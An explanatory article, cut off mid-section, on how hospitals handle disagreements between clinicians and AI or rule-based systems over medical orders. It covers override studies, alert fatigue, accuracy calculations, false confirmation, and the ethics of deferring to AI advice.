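# What to do when a clinician and an AI system disagree about a medical order

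## How medical orders are written, checked and disputed

A medical order is a clinician's formal instruction that a patient receive a drug, test, procedure or other treatment. Clinicians in many hospitals now type their orders into an electronic record, where software checks each order against the patient's information and warns of possible errors. For decades this software ran on fixed rules. Hospitals are now adding AI systems that check orders or draft them from the conversation between doctor and patient. When the software and the responsible clinician disagree, as they sometimes will, someone must decide whether the order goes ahead, waits, or is escalated, meaning passed to another person or body with the authority to settle the disagreement.

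Electronic prescribing has not eliminated medication errors. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) cites an estimate that these errors cause 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more, although hospitals there already prescribe electronically.

### The path of a drug order

A doctor might order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a patient who takes warfarin. Warfarin is a blood thinner that prevents dangerous clots, but the gap between too low a dose and too high a dose is small. *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* cites two early reviews in which 1.7% to 3% of patients on warfarin had a major bleed each year and 0.6% to 0.8% had a fatal one. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so the usual dose has a stronger effect. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed (Strom and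 Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

Suppose a clinician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin. If the patient has a simple urinary infection, other antibiotics would usually treat it, and a few hours' wait does little harm. If the patient has Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal lung infection that attacks people with weak immune systems and can kill them, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the standard first treatment. The sensible course is then usually to start it promptly, watch the patient's clotting closely and lower the warfarin dose as needed. A check that looks only at the two drugs will produce the same warning in both cases.

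The doctor chooses the drug, dose, route and duration on a screen and signs the order. If a warning appears, the doctor has roughly the choices that *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) listed for an early alert system: proceed, revise the order, stop it, or order laboratory tests. For the warfarin patient, a revision might mean a different antibiotic, and the test would measure how fast the blood clots.

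The signed order then goes to a pharmacist, who reviews it before the pharmacy releases the drug. The pharmacist can approve it, call the doctor to propose a change, or decline to dispense. Local law and hospital policy determine whether the pharmacist may also change the order without asking. They often allow small changes, such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function under an agreed protocol. The nurse who gives the drug comes last and ordinarily cannot rewrite a doctor's order, but can withhold the dose, question the doctor, and take the matter to a senior nurse, a pharmacist or a more senior doctor.

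These powers can be hard to use. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, published a guideline in 2008 for nurses and pharmacists who suspect that an order could harm a patient. Staff often hold such concerns back, according to the summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Resolving human conflicts when questions about the safety of medical orders arise* (2018). When they do speak up, a confident colleague may persuade them to drop the concern. In one ISMP example in *Staffers often dismissed when they voice safety concerns*, a pharmacist notices that a dose differs from the protocol, but a physician convinces the pharmacist that it is correct.

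Staff who doubt an order do not protect themselves by giving way. HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for health professionals, describes the case of an Ohio physician whom prosecutors accused of hastening the deaths of 14 patients with large opioid doses. Some of the fentanyl orders were as high as 2,000 micrograms, and staff had doubted them. The physician was acquitted of the homicide charges, but many of the pharmacists and nurses lost their jobs.

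### Soft stops, hard stops and overrides

Software can warn a clinician about an order or block it. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop is a block that the ordering clinician cannot lift alone. An override is the clinician's decision to proceed against the system's warning or recommendation.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, counted what happened to the 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. At the lowest level, the system only shows the physician a reminder, and 1% of the flagged prescriptions were withheld or replaced. At the middle level, the physician must revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and 54% were withheld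 or replaced. At the top level, the physician must revise the prescription, and 97% were withheld or replaced. Some of the increase may be due to differences in the errors, since a hospital has reason to keep its strictest level for the most obvious mistakes.

The details of the override rule also matter at the middle level, because they leave the final decision with the physician who wrote the order, even when a pharmacist reviews it. If a pharmacist is online, the physician's written reason goes to that pharmacist. The prescription is issued if the pharmacist approves it or does not respond within 30 seconds. If the pharmacist refuses, the physician can still issue it by recording a further reason.

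The best test of a hard stop involved warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In August 2006, Strom and colleagues began a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, randomly assigning nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned any clinician who ordered the two drugs together, as was already the hospital's practice. In the other group, a pop-up window blocked the order unless the clinician called the pharmacy or entered that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia. Clinicians used the second option seven times. Because it did not require a pharmacist, the researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop.

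Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 comparable orders in the control group. The ten-minute window probably overstates the block's effect, since a pharmacist's call may come later than that. The effect weakened after the first three months, but a large difference remained at the end of the study.

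The trial ended early because of four patients in the pop-up group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received the appropriate preventive course. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to halt the study. The board had at first doubted that it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group. It remains unknown whether the block prevented enough bleeding to outweigh the delays, because the researchers had not reviewed what happened to the patients who went on to take both drugs.

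### Why clinicians dismiss most warnings

Most drug alerts are soft stops, and clinicians override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For drug interaction alerts, the kind that the warfarin order sets off, the range was 56.3% to 95.6%. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%), as the alert recommended. Many overrides are therefore partial agreements, in which the doctor accepts that the risk is real and plans to manage it. That would be a reasonable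 response to the warning in the Pneumocystis case.

It is harder to establish whether the clinicians were right. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert reviewers judged from none to 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate. Each study used its own criteria, and reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread reflects differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria more than careless reading. In primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings, clinicians still overrode 60% of interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 of those overrides, all from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and rated 68.2% appropriate. Almost a third were inappropriate, and some of these exposed patients to heart damage or a sharp fall in blood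 pressure.

Much of the explanation is that when few orders are dangerous, even a check that catches most of them can produce mostly false warnings. If 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, a check that catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the safe orders will produce 108 warnings, 99 of them false. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would be right eleven times in twelve, but would let nine dangerous orders through. A more selective check might flag only 1 in 100 safe orders and catch 6 of the dangerous ones. More than a third of its warnings would be correct, but it would miss four dangerous orders instead of one.

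Alerts can be unhelpful. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, in a sample deliberately drawn from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Some alerts have little to do with safety. Doctors surveyed in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* most disliked a notice that the pharmacy's checking deadline had passed, followed by one saying that the hospital would lose reimbursement on a prescription with too many drugs. Other alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a hospital admission alert that fired when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

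After enough false alarms, clinicians dismiss alerts by habit and miss the true ones, a pattern known as alert fatigue. To reduce this, Wolters Kluwer's *Pharmacy leaders can impact patient care through precision drug alerting* (2025) recommends showing pharmacists every interaction alert and prescribers only those that call for an action. The company sells drug-alert software, so it has an interest in the advice, but the logic is sound because a pharmacist has more reason than a busy prescriber to read a long list.

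Some doctors err towards accepting alerts. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital physician named Patel describes colleagues who started antibiotics because an alert had suggested infection, and who hesitated because they felt uneasy about overriding a recommendation. A low override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is working well.

### Four roles for software

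Nearly all the override studies concern the oldest type of software, which applies fixed rules. If the record lists warfarin and the new order contains trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the software shows a warning. These rules are easy to inspect, but their output depends entirely on how they are written. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists revised one dosing rule, for a steroid nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Tang and colleagues report that flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

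Machine-learning checks flag orders that are unusual or resemble past mistakes. One method, anomaly detection, uses old records to estimate the probability of an order for a given kind of patient, P(order | patient), and flags the order when that probability falls below a set value. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes a chart review of alerts from MedAware, a commercial system of this type. Three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, or about 56% of all alerts. That is a far higher share than for many rule-based alerts. But an improbable order can be correct. For example, a high antibiotic dose may be right for a rare pneumonia. The method also misses mistakes that doctors make often, because the old records make those orders seem probable.

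The other common method trains a classifier on past orders labelled right or wrong, but the labels can be unreliable. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 studies published up to April 2025, describes a model trained on orders that clinicians had cancelled, although only about 70% of those cancellations reflected true errors. The classifiers typically had a 71% to 92% chance of ranking a random wrong order above a random right one, compared with 50% for guessing. Few studies tested a model prospectively or at a second hospital, and studies of anomaly detection did not systematically measure how many errors the software missed.

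Large language models can both review orders and propose them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, ran a model on a Chinese hospital's own server and gave it the official package insert for each drug on a prescription. The inserts cut the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Working alone on 213 past prescriptions, the model flagged all 62 that senior pharmacists considered inappropriate, along with 15 that they considered sound. The sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the study doesn't show how the model would handle an interaction such as the one between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Language models can also introduce errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*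 (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions, gave a dangerously high drug dose.

The big suppliers of record software are selling AI that drafts orders. In February 2026 Epic released AI Charting, which listens to a visit, writes the doctor's note and queues up orders based on the conversation. Clinicians must review the suggested orders before placing them, according to Healthcare Dive, which also reports that Epic's software ran in more than 42% of American acute care hospitals in 2024. Oracle (2026) announced a similar feature the same month. It drafts prescriptions, laboratory orders and imaging orders, using the patient's history, the physician's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences. Such a draft may reproduce a doctor's habits, good or bad, and so offer little independent check on them. The roles in a dispute are also reversed, because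 the software proposes the order and the clinician objects by editing or deleting it.

AI that checks orders is moving into hospitals more slowly. NUHS (2026), a public hospital group in Singapore whose pharmacists review almost 6,600 medication orders a day, has built a tool called MedVerify that screens orders for wrong doses, contraindications and interactions. In one case it flagged an anti-nausea drug and an antipsychotic that together can cause movement disorders, and sent the order to a pharmacist. The tool was about 95% accurate in early testing. If that held in daily use, it would misjudge about 330 orders a day, and the accuracy figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. The group plans to introduce its pharmacy tools in stages from the end of 2027. In the United States, the American Pharmacists Association said in 2025 that automatic approval of orders with AI help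 was still at the pilot stage.

An agent here means an AI system that issues the order itself, leaving the clinician only a veto before or after the fact. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Epic is exploring agents to reduce appointment delays when staff are short. Hospitals can adopt such features more slowly than suppliers release them. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026), published a month earlier, reports that the health system in Savannah, Georgia, was planning to introduce the features gradually under clinical oversight.

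## What counts as a disagreement, and what it shows about who is right

Many overrides are partial agreements, so override rates do not show how often clinicians and software disagree. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) defines a disagreement as a situation in which the AI system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action. For a medical order, this means that the two favour different actions, such as different drugs, doses or treatment times. A doctor who overrides the warfarin warning disagrees with it if they plan no precautions, but not if they take the precautions it recommends.

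### Situations that resemble disagreement

An AI system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own output being right. A system might propose the same antibiotic as the doctor but give it only a 55% chance of being the best choice. That low confidence may give the doctor a reason to look again, but the two agree on the order. A system may also abstain, meaning it makes no recommendation, so the doctor has no opposing recommendation to answer.

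*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested an AI system on the records of patients with a blood cancer, separated cases in which two human readers gave different answers from cases in which only one reader answered. A senior haematologist settled the disagreements. When only one reader answered, the haematologist checked that answer independently instead of accepting it by default. The same caution makes sense for orders, because an AI system's abstention is no evidence that the clinician is right. The study also had a category for differences too small to alter a clinical decision.

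A nuisance alert gives clinicians information that is irrelevant or that they already know. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians frequently complain about such alerts. One example is a high blood pressure warning for a patient whose doctor is already treating the condition. Unlike a false alarm, the warning is accurate, and the doctor has nothing to dispute. A hospital that escalated every dismissed alert would send its reviewers many orders that nobody contests.

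Clinicians often disagree with each other, which makes their disagreements a useful comparison for those between a clinician and an AI system. The comparison is imperfect because two clinicians can explain their reasons, change their minds and share responsibility for the result, while an AI system may produce an explanation but can't share the responsibility. In *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), six physicians and nurse practitioners sorted readings from patients' home monitors into four levels of urgency. On average, two clinicians chose the same level for 59.7% of the readings they both saw, and an AI system matched an individual clinician on 62.1%. When clinicians graded a reading a second time, they repeated their earlier choice only 75.8% of the time. A clinician who disagrees with the AI system might therefore have disagreed with a colleague too, or with their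 own judgement on another day.

Some disagreements reveal a mistake, while others are about choices on which competent people differ. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI-written medical notes. A note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or leaves it out, but clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough. With orders, there is one correct answer to whether a dose exceeds the protocol's limit for a patient's kidney function, but there may be more than one reasonable answer to whether to start an antibiotic tonight or wait for a test result.

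### Evidence, weighing and values

Pozzi and colleagues trace disagreements to differences in evidence, in the weight given to evidence, and in values. In the warfarin case, the record might list the drug although the patient has told the doctor that they stopped taking it a month ago. Or the AI system might have used a clotting result from this morning that the doctor has not opened. Supplying the missing fact can often end such a dispute. That becomes harder as systems draw on more kinds of data, because the doctor can't easily tell which facts produced the recommendation.

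More facts will not settle a dispute when both sides have the same evidence but weigh it differently. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often leads to such disputes. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Sivaraman and colleagues explain that it is unclear whether doctors should give vasopressors early or try fluids first, and that the choice is harder when the patient has heart failure or kidney injury.

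Judgements of harm seem especially prone to this kind of difference. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared clinicians with an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's decisions. They agreed moderately on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (0.21). The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. This one-sided gap suggests a stricter standard of safety more than scattered mistakes by the judge. The clinicians also agreed with one another less about harm than about anything else they rated.

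A dispute over values can persist even when both sides agree on the risks. *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, by Pozzi and Jongsma, describes a hypothetical 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The AI system advises immediate admission, and the physician prefers outpatient follow-up. Suppose both estimate a 5% chance of a serious heart problem. They could still differ on whether that risk justifies a night in hospital, and the answer depends partly on how the patient feels about the risk and the stay. Two cautious recommendations can also conflict, as when one aims to prevent a clot and the other a bleed. Talking with the patient might resolve that conflict, but a more accurate prediction would not.

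### Illustrative calculations

Suppose a clinician and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient should receive a drug. The clinician is right 95% of the time and the AI system 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the AI system is no more likely to be wrong when the clinician is wrong. Out of 1,000 orders, only the clinician is right in 95 (10% of 950), and only the AI system is right in 45 (90% of 50). They therefore disagree on 140 orders, or 14%, and the AI system is right in 32% of those. If the two accuracy rates are swapped, the AI system is right in 68% of the disagreements.

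In general, if the AI system is right with probability a and the clinician with probability c, the AI system's share of the disagreements is:

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + c(1 − a)]

When the clinician and the AI system are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, whether both are right 60% of the time or 99%. When both are very accurate, a small difference in accuracy changes that share a lot. A clinician who is right 99% of the time will be right in about three-quarters of disagreements with an AI system that is right 97% of the time.

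The second calculation uses an order checker that is half as likely to flag a sound order as the one in the earlier alert-fatigue example. Suppose 1% of 10,000 orders are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct, although it classifies 95% of all the orders correctly. Because the clinicians wrote 99% of the orders correctly, they are right in most of the disputes, as in the earlier example.

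Even so, a flagged order has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for all orders and about 0.1% for orders without a flag. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at the order again, but not to cancel it automatically. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common wrong orders are. If 10% of orders were wrong, two-thirds of the same checker's flags would be correct.

In practice, clinicians and AI systems seldom err independently. An incorrect weight in the patient's record can mislead both, and an AI system trained on past orders can learn clinicians' mistakes. In the table, the accuracies are the same as in the first calculation, 95% for the clinician and 90% for the AI system, but both are wrong on 30 orders instead of 5.

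| Out of 1,000 orders | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the clinician right | 95 | 70 |
| Only the AI system right | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| AI system's share of disagreements | 32% | 22% |

When the clinician and the AI system tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Six times as many wrong orders also go through without anyone objecting. Similarly, if the order checker caught only 50 of the 100 wrong orders because it missed the same errors as the clinicians, 9% of its flags would be correct instead of 15%.

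When a clinician and an AI system disagree about an order, both can be wrong. One side must be right about a yes-or-no question, but an order also has a dose, a route and a time, and the two sides can make different mistakes. This hardly matters if one side is right on 95% of orders and the other on 90%, because with independent errors both are wrong on only 5 orders in 1,000. It matters much more when the best order is hard to find. If each side independently finds it half the time, both miss it in a quarter of cases, and choosing between their answers in those cases can't produce the best order.

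### Studies that checked who was right

Researchers can't tell who is right from the number of disagreements alone. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) shows this with data from two clinicians and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, who each answered the same 5,105 yes-or-no questions. All three agreed on 66.2% of them. If they were right whenever all three agreed, the clinicians could be 87.6% accurate and the model 66.2%, or the model could be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. Researchers need an independent source of correct answers to tell these possibilities apart.

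In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians, from junior residents to professors, to classify 100 images of the ear without help. Three months later the clinicians classified the same images again with an AI system's answers in view. The main options were chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The correct answers were the diagnoses on which two ear specialists had independently agreed. The clinicians' first answer differed from the AI system's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The published counts imply that the AI system was right in 443 to 448 of these, or about 89%. The formula above gives a similar figure, 91%, for clinicians who were right 64% of the time and an AI system that was right 95% of the time.

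The clinicians accepted the AI system's answer in 395 of the disagreements, and 379 of those final answers were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those final answers were correct. Even the professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. In this setting, a clinician's insistence was weak evidence that the clinician was right.

However, the setting favoured the AI system. The researchers had discarded every image on which the two specialists disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases, and they included only ears with at least one of the listed conditions. The clinicians saw a single still image with no patient history, and typically spent three seconds on it. A doctor with the patient in the room would have evidence the AI system lacked. The study also tested only the ability to name a disease, which is just part of deciding on an order.

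Who is right more often also depends on the clinician. In a reply to a comment on their skin cancer research, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) analyzed 1,508 decisions in which 109 physicians had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI system was right in 80% of all decisions and in 359 of the 505 disagreements (71%). It was right in only 13 of 39 disagreements with the 15 best physicians, but in 104 of 128 with the 20 weakest. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers ranked the physicians by their accuracy in the same study. Even so, the results show that one average can mislead a hospital whose staff range from trainees to specialists.

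Kim and colleagues had physicians judge disputes over the home-monitor readings. Their AI agent looked up each patient's records and assigned the reading one of four levels: emergency, urgent, monitor, or not an issue. Three clinicians also graded each reading, and in 467 cases at least two of them chose the same level. The agent chose a higher level than this majority in 105 cases and a lower one in 38. Two other physicians then reviewed the 17 cases in which the agent was at least two levels higher. After discussion, they judged the agent's level justified in 11 cases and debatable in 6, and sided with the majority in none. "Debatable" meant that the right level lay between the majority's and the agent's.

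In one of the 17 cases, an 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 11 pounds in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. Most of the clinicians graded her weight reading "not an issue", while the agent called it urgent. One of the two physicians agreed with the agent, and the other called it an emergency. The clinicians who missed the problem could see her weight trend and hospital history, but the six clinicians' median times per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds.

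The 17 out of 17 result is less decisive than it looks. The two physicians saw the agent's reasoning before they decided, which may have persuaded them. Nobody adjudicated the 38 cases in which the agent chose a lower level, where a mistake could leave a sick patient without help. All the researchers have ties to AnsibleHealth, the company that built the agent. An unusually large share of the readings also showed real problems, since the majority graded 22% of them urgent or emergency. The majority endorsed 64% of the agent's urgent and emergency grades. If only 1% of readings had deserved those grades, the figure would have been about 6% with the same error rates.

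Treatment choices are harder to mark as right or wrong. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans for fluids and vasopressors. Five specialists had rated every plan without seeing the AI system's advice. Physicians working alone chose a top-rated plan in 47.1% of decisions, and following the AI system every time would have led to one in only 31.8%. If their errors had been independent, the physician and the AI system would both have missed the top-rated plans in about 36% of decisions.

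Physicians who saw the AI system's single recommended treatment chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time. The improvement over working alone was not statistically significant, but they did far better than they would have by always following the recommendation. When the advice was poor, plans one step away from the recommendation were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. For example, a physician might accept the recommended amount of fluid but change the vasopressor. A procedure that forces a choice between the physician's first plan and the AI system's would rule out such revisions.

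In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, the sepsis system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions. That advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal results or widely differing treatment options. Disputes are likely to be more common with such patients, so a system may be right less often when a doctor objects than its overall accuracy suggests.

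In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) checked physicians' predictions against what had happened to real patients. Twenty physicians predicted whether immunotherapy had controlled each patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with an AI system's prediction and explanation, and their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They adopted 74.5% of the correct suggestions, but the lung cancer experts among them also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones, and the non-experts followed 63.6%. The clinicians in the ear study were much more selective. When they disagreed with the AI system, they accepted about 85% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a recommendation was right just because its doctors accepted it.

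### False confirmation

A clinician who disagrees with an AI system can go wrong by rejecting correct advice or by giving up a correct view for bad advice. Rosenbacke (2025) calls the first a true conflict error and the second a false conflict error. In the skin cancer study, the AI system contradicted 146 correct diagnoses, and the physicians changed 64 of them. If a hospital compares only the final order with the AI system's advice, a false conflict error will look like agreement, so the software has to save the clinician's first choice as well.

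A procedure triggered only by disagreement will miss every case of false confirmation, in which the clinician and the AI system agree and are both wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, argue from simulations that false confirmation is likely to be pervasive in practice and very hard to detect. The agreement may also make the error harder to correct. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may examine an AI output less closely when it matches what they already suspect.

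How often a clinician and an AI system are both wrong when they agree varies widely. In the skin cancer study, physicians and the AI system initially agreed in 1,003 cases, and both were wrong in 150 of them (15%). The physicians kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of the 150. Independent errors would have produced only about 100 such cases, although Wies and colleagues describe the two sides' correctness as independent because the physicians answered before they saw the advice. Some moles and melanomas are probably deceptive enough to mislead both, even when each judges alone. In the ear study, the counts imply that both were wrong in only 9 to 14 of 801 agreements. That AI system was more accurate, and every image was clear enough for the specialists to agree on.

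Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that clinicians reach their own decision before consulting the AI system. This keeps the AI system from shaping the first judgement, but the skin cancer figures show it doesn't prevent shared errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that when disagreements trigger a review, someone should also review a random sample of agreements without seeing the AI system's verdict. They cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

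Random review is better at measuring false confirmation than at stopping it. In the second calculation, the checker raised no objection to 9,415 orders, of which 10 were wrong. A reviewer who examined 1,000 of those orders at random would expect to find about one of the 10. To protect the other patients, a hospital would have to select some orders for independent review based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether or not anyone had objected to them.

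## Whether the AI system, the clinician or a third person should prevail

Pozzi and colleagues sort ethicists' proposals for resolving these disagreements into three approaches. Under deference, the clinician follows the AI system. Under overruling, the clinician has the final say. Under the second-opinion approach, another physician examines the case.

### A small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues apply these approaches to an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners such as warfarin). Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and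 monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable, has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and worries about bleeding. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years.

Up to 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, but doctors have not settled whether the smallest clots always need treatment. American guidelines suggest treating high-risk patients and only monitoring low-risk ones, according to Medicom, which publishes conference reports. Medicom also describes a study in which patients who went without anticoagulants had more new clots than expected.

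Researchers are still running trials. CTIS's *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation for Low-risk Patients with Isolated Subsegmental Pulmonary Embolism* lists one that is recruiting 276 patients, and Veeva's *Stopping anticoagulation for isolated or incidental subsegmental pulmonary embolism* describes a British one with a planned enrolment of 1,466. The smaller trial excludes people with severe kidney problems or a high risk of bleeding, according to the trial-listing website Power, so its result may not apply to Dr Parker's patient.

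### Deference: follow the more accurate party

The argument for deference runs as follows:

1. The AI system is more accurate than the clinician on questions of this kind.
2. A clinician who can't tell when the AI system is wrong will make fewer mistakes by always following it than by choosing case by case.
3. A clinician ought to give the order that is most likely to be right.
4. Therefore, when the two disagree, the clinician ought to follow the AI system.

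The philosophers Bjerring and Busch come close to this view in a 2021 paper that Pozzi and colleagues quote. They hold that a practitioner who meets her "epistemic obligation", her duty to believe what the evidence best supports, will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. Experience she can't put into words may excuse departing from the system's verdict, but she has to justify the departure.

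Grote and Berens (2020) defend a milder version. They imagine a dermatologist and an AI system that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence, when the dermatologist can't see the system's reasoning. Deferring to the system seems reasonable to them because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, so it resembles a panel of colleagues outvoting one doctor. However, those experts haven't met the patient.

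The evidence that AI systems are more accurate has grown quickly. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, collects studies that compared physicians with AI systems working alone. These are its results on treatment decisions and emergency care:

| Task | Physicians | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Management of written cases (GPT-4, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.7% |
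| Management of written cases (o1, 2026) | 34% | 89% |
| Suitable treatment plan at a first visit, with actors as patients | 72% | 95% |
| Diagnosis at emergency triage, 76 real cases | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Diagnosis from past emergency records | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Relevant procedures requested, same records | 38.3% | 53.5% |

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often overstate how well AI systems would do in practice. Most of these studies used tidy written cases, past records or actors who typed their answers, which left out much of what a doctor learns at the bedside. However, developers have since replaced every model in the table with stronger ones, so the gap on written cases has probably widened.

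An AI system that is accurate on average can also give dangerous advice. In a test described in the same comment, 31 language models answered real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, and their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The claim that AI systems are more accurate than clinicians is therefore strong for reasoning from a written record but much less certain for orders at the bedside. It also fails in the pulmonary embolism case because PE-TER is only as good as the clinicians, so only the milder version of deference could apply there.

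Even if the AI system is more accurate overall, a clinician might know when to depart from it. Dr Parker has seen the patient and heard about the earlier trouble with anticoagulants. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER based its advice on stable and otherwise healthy patients who did best on a full dose. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, which gives Dr Parker a specific reason to doubt the recommendation.

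The best current reply is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, a human who tries to correct the AI's errors will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay's evidence. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, adding a human lowered performance where the AI system was better alone and raised it where the human was better alone. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts distrust it most.

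The sepsis trial in the previous section, where physicians outperformed the AI system, fits the other half of that pattern. The case for deference thus depends on whether the system is better at the disputed task, which a hospital needs local evidence to determine. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that some recent studies found physicians equal or better, for example on cases with atypical features. Two of the four also have a financial stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

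The last premise, that a clinician ought to give the order most likely to be right, assumes that the right order doesn't depend on the patient's wishes. Suppose Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on these invented figures: without anticoagulants, 4% of such patients have another clot and 1% have a major bleed; with a full dose, 1% have another clot and 6% have a major bleed. Giving 100 patients a full dose would prevent three clots and cause five major bleeds, so it makes sense only for a patient who considers a clot more than about 1.7 times as bad as a bleed. The right order therefore depends on how the patient compares the two harms, and estimating the risks more accurately would not determine that.

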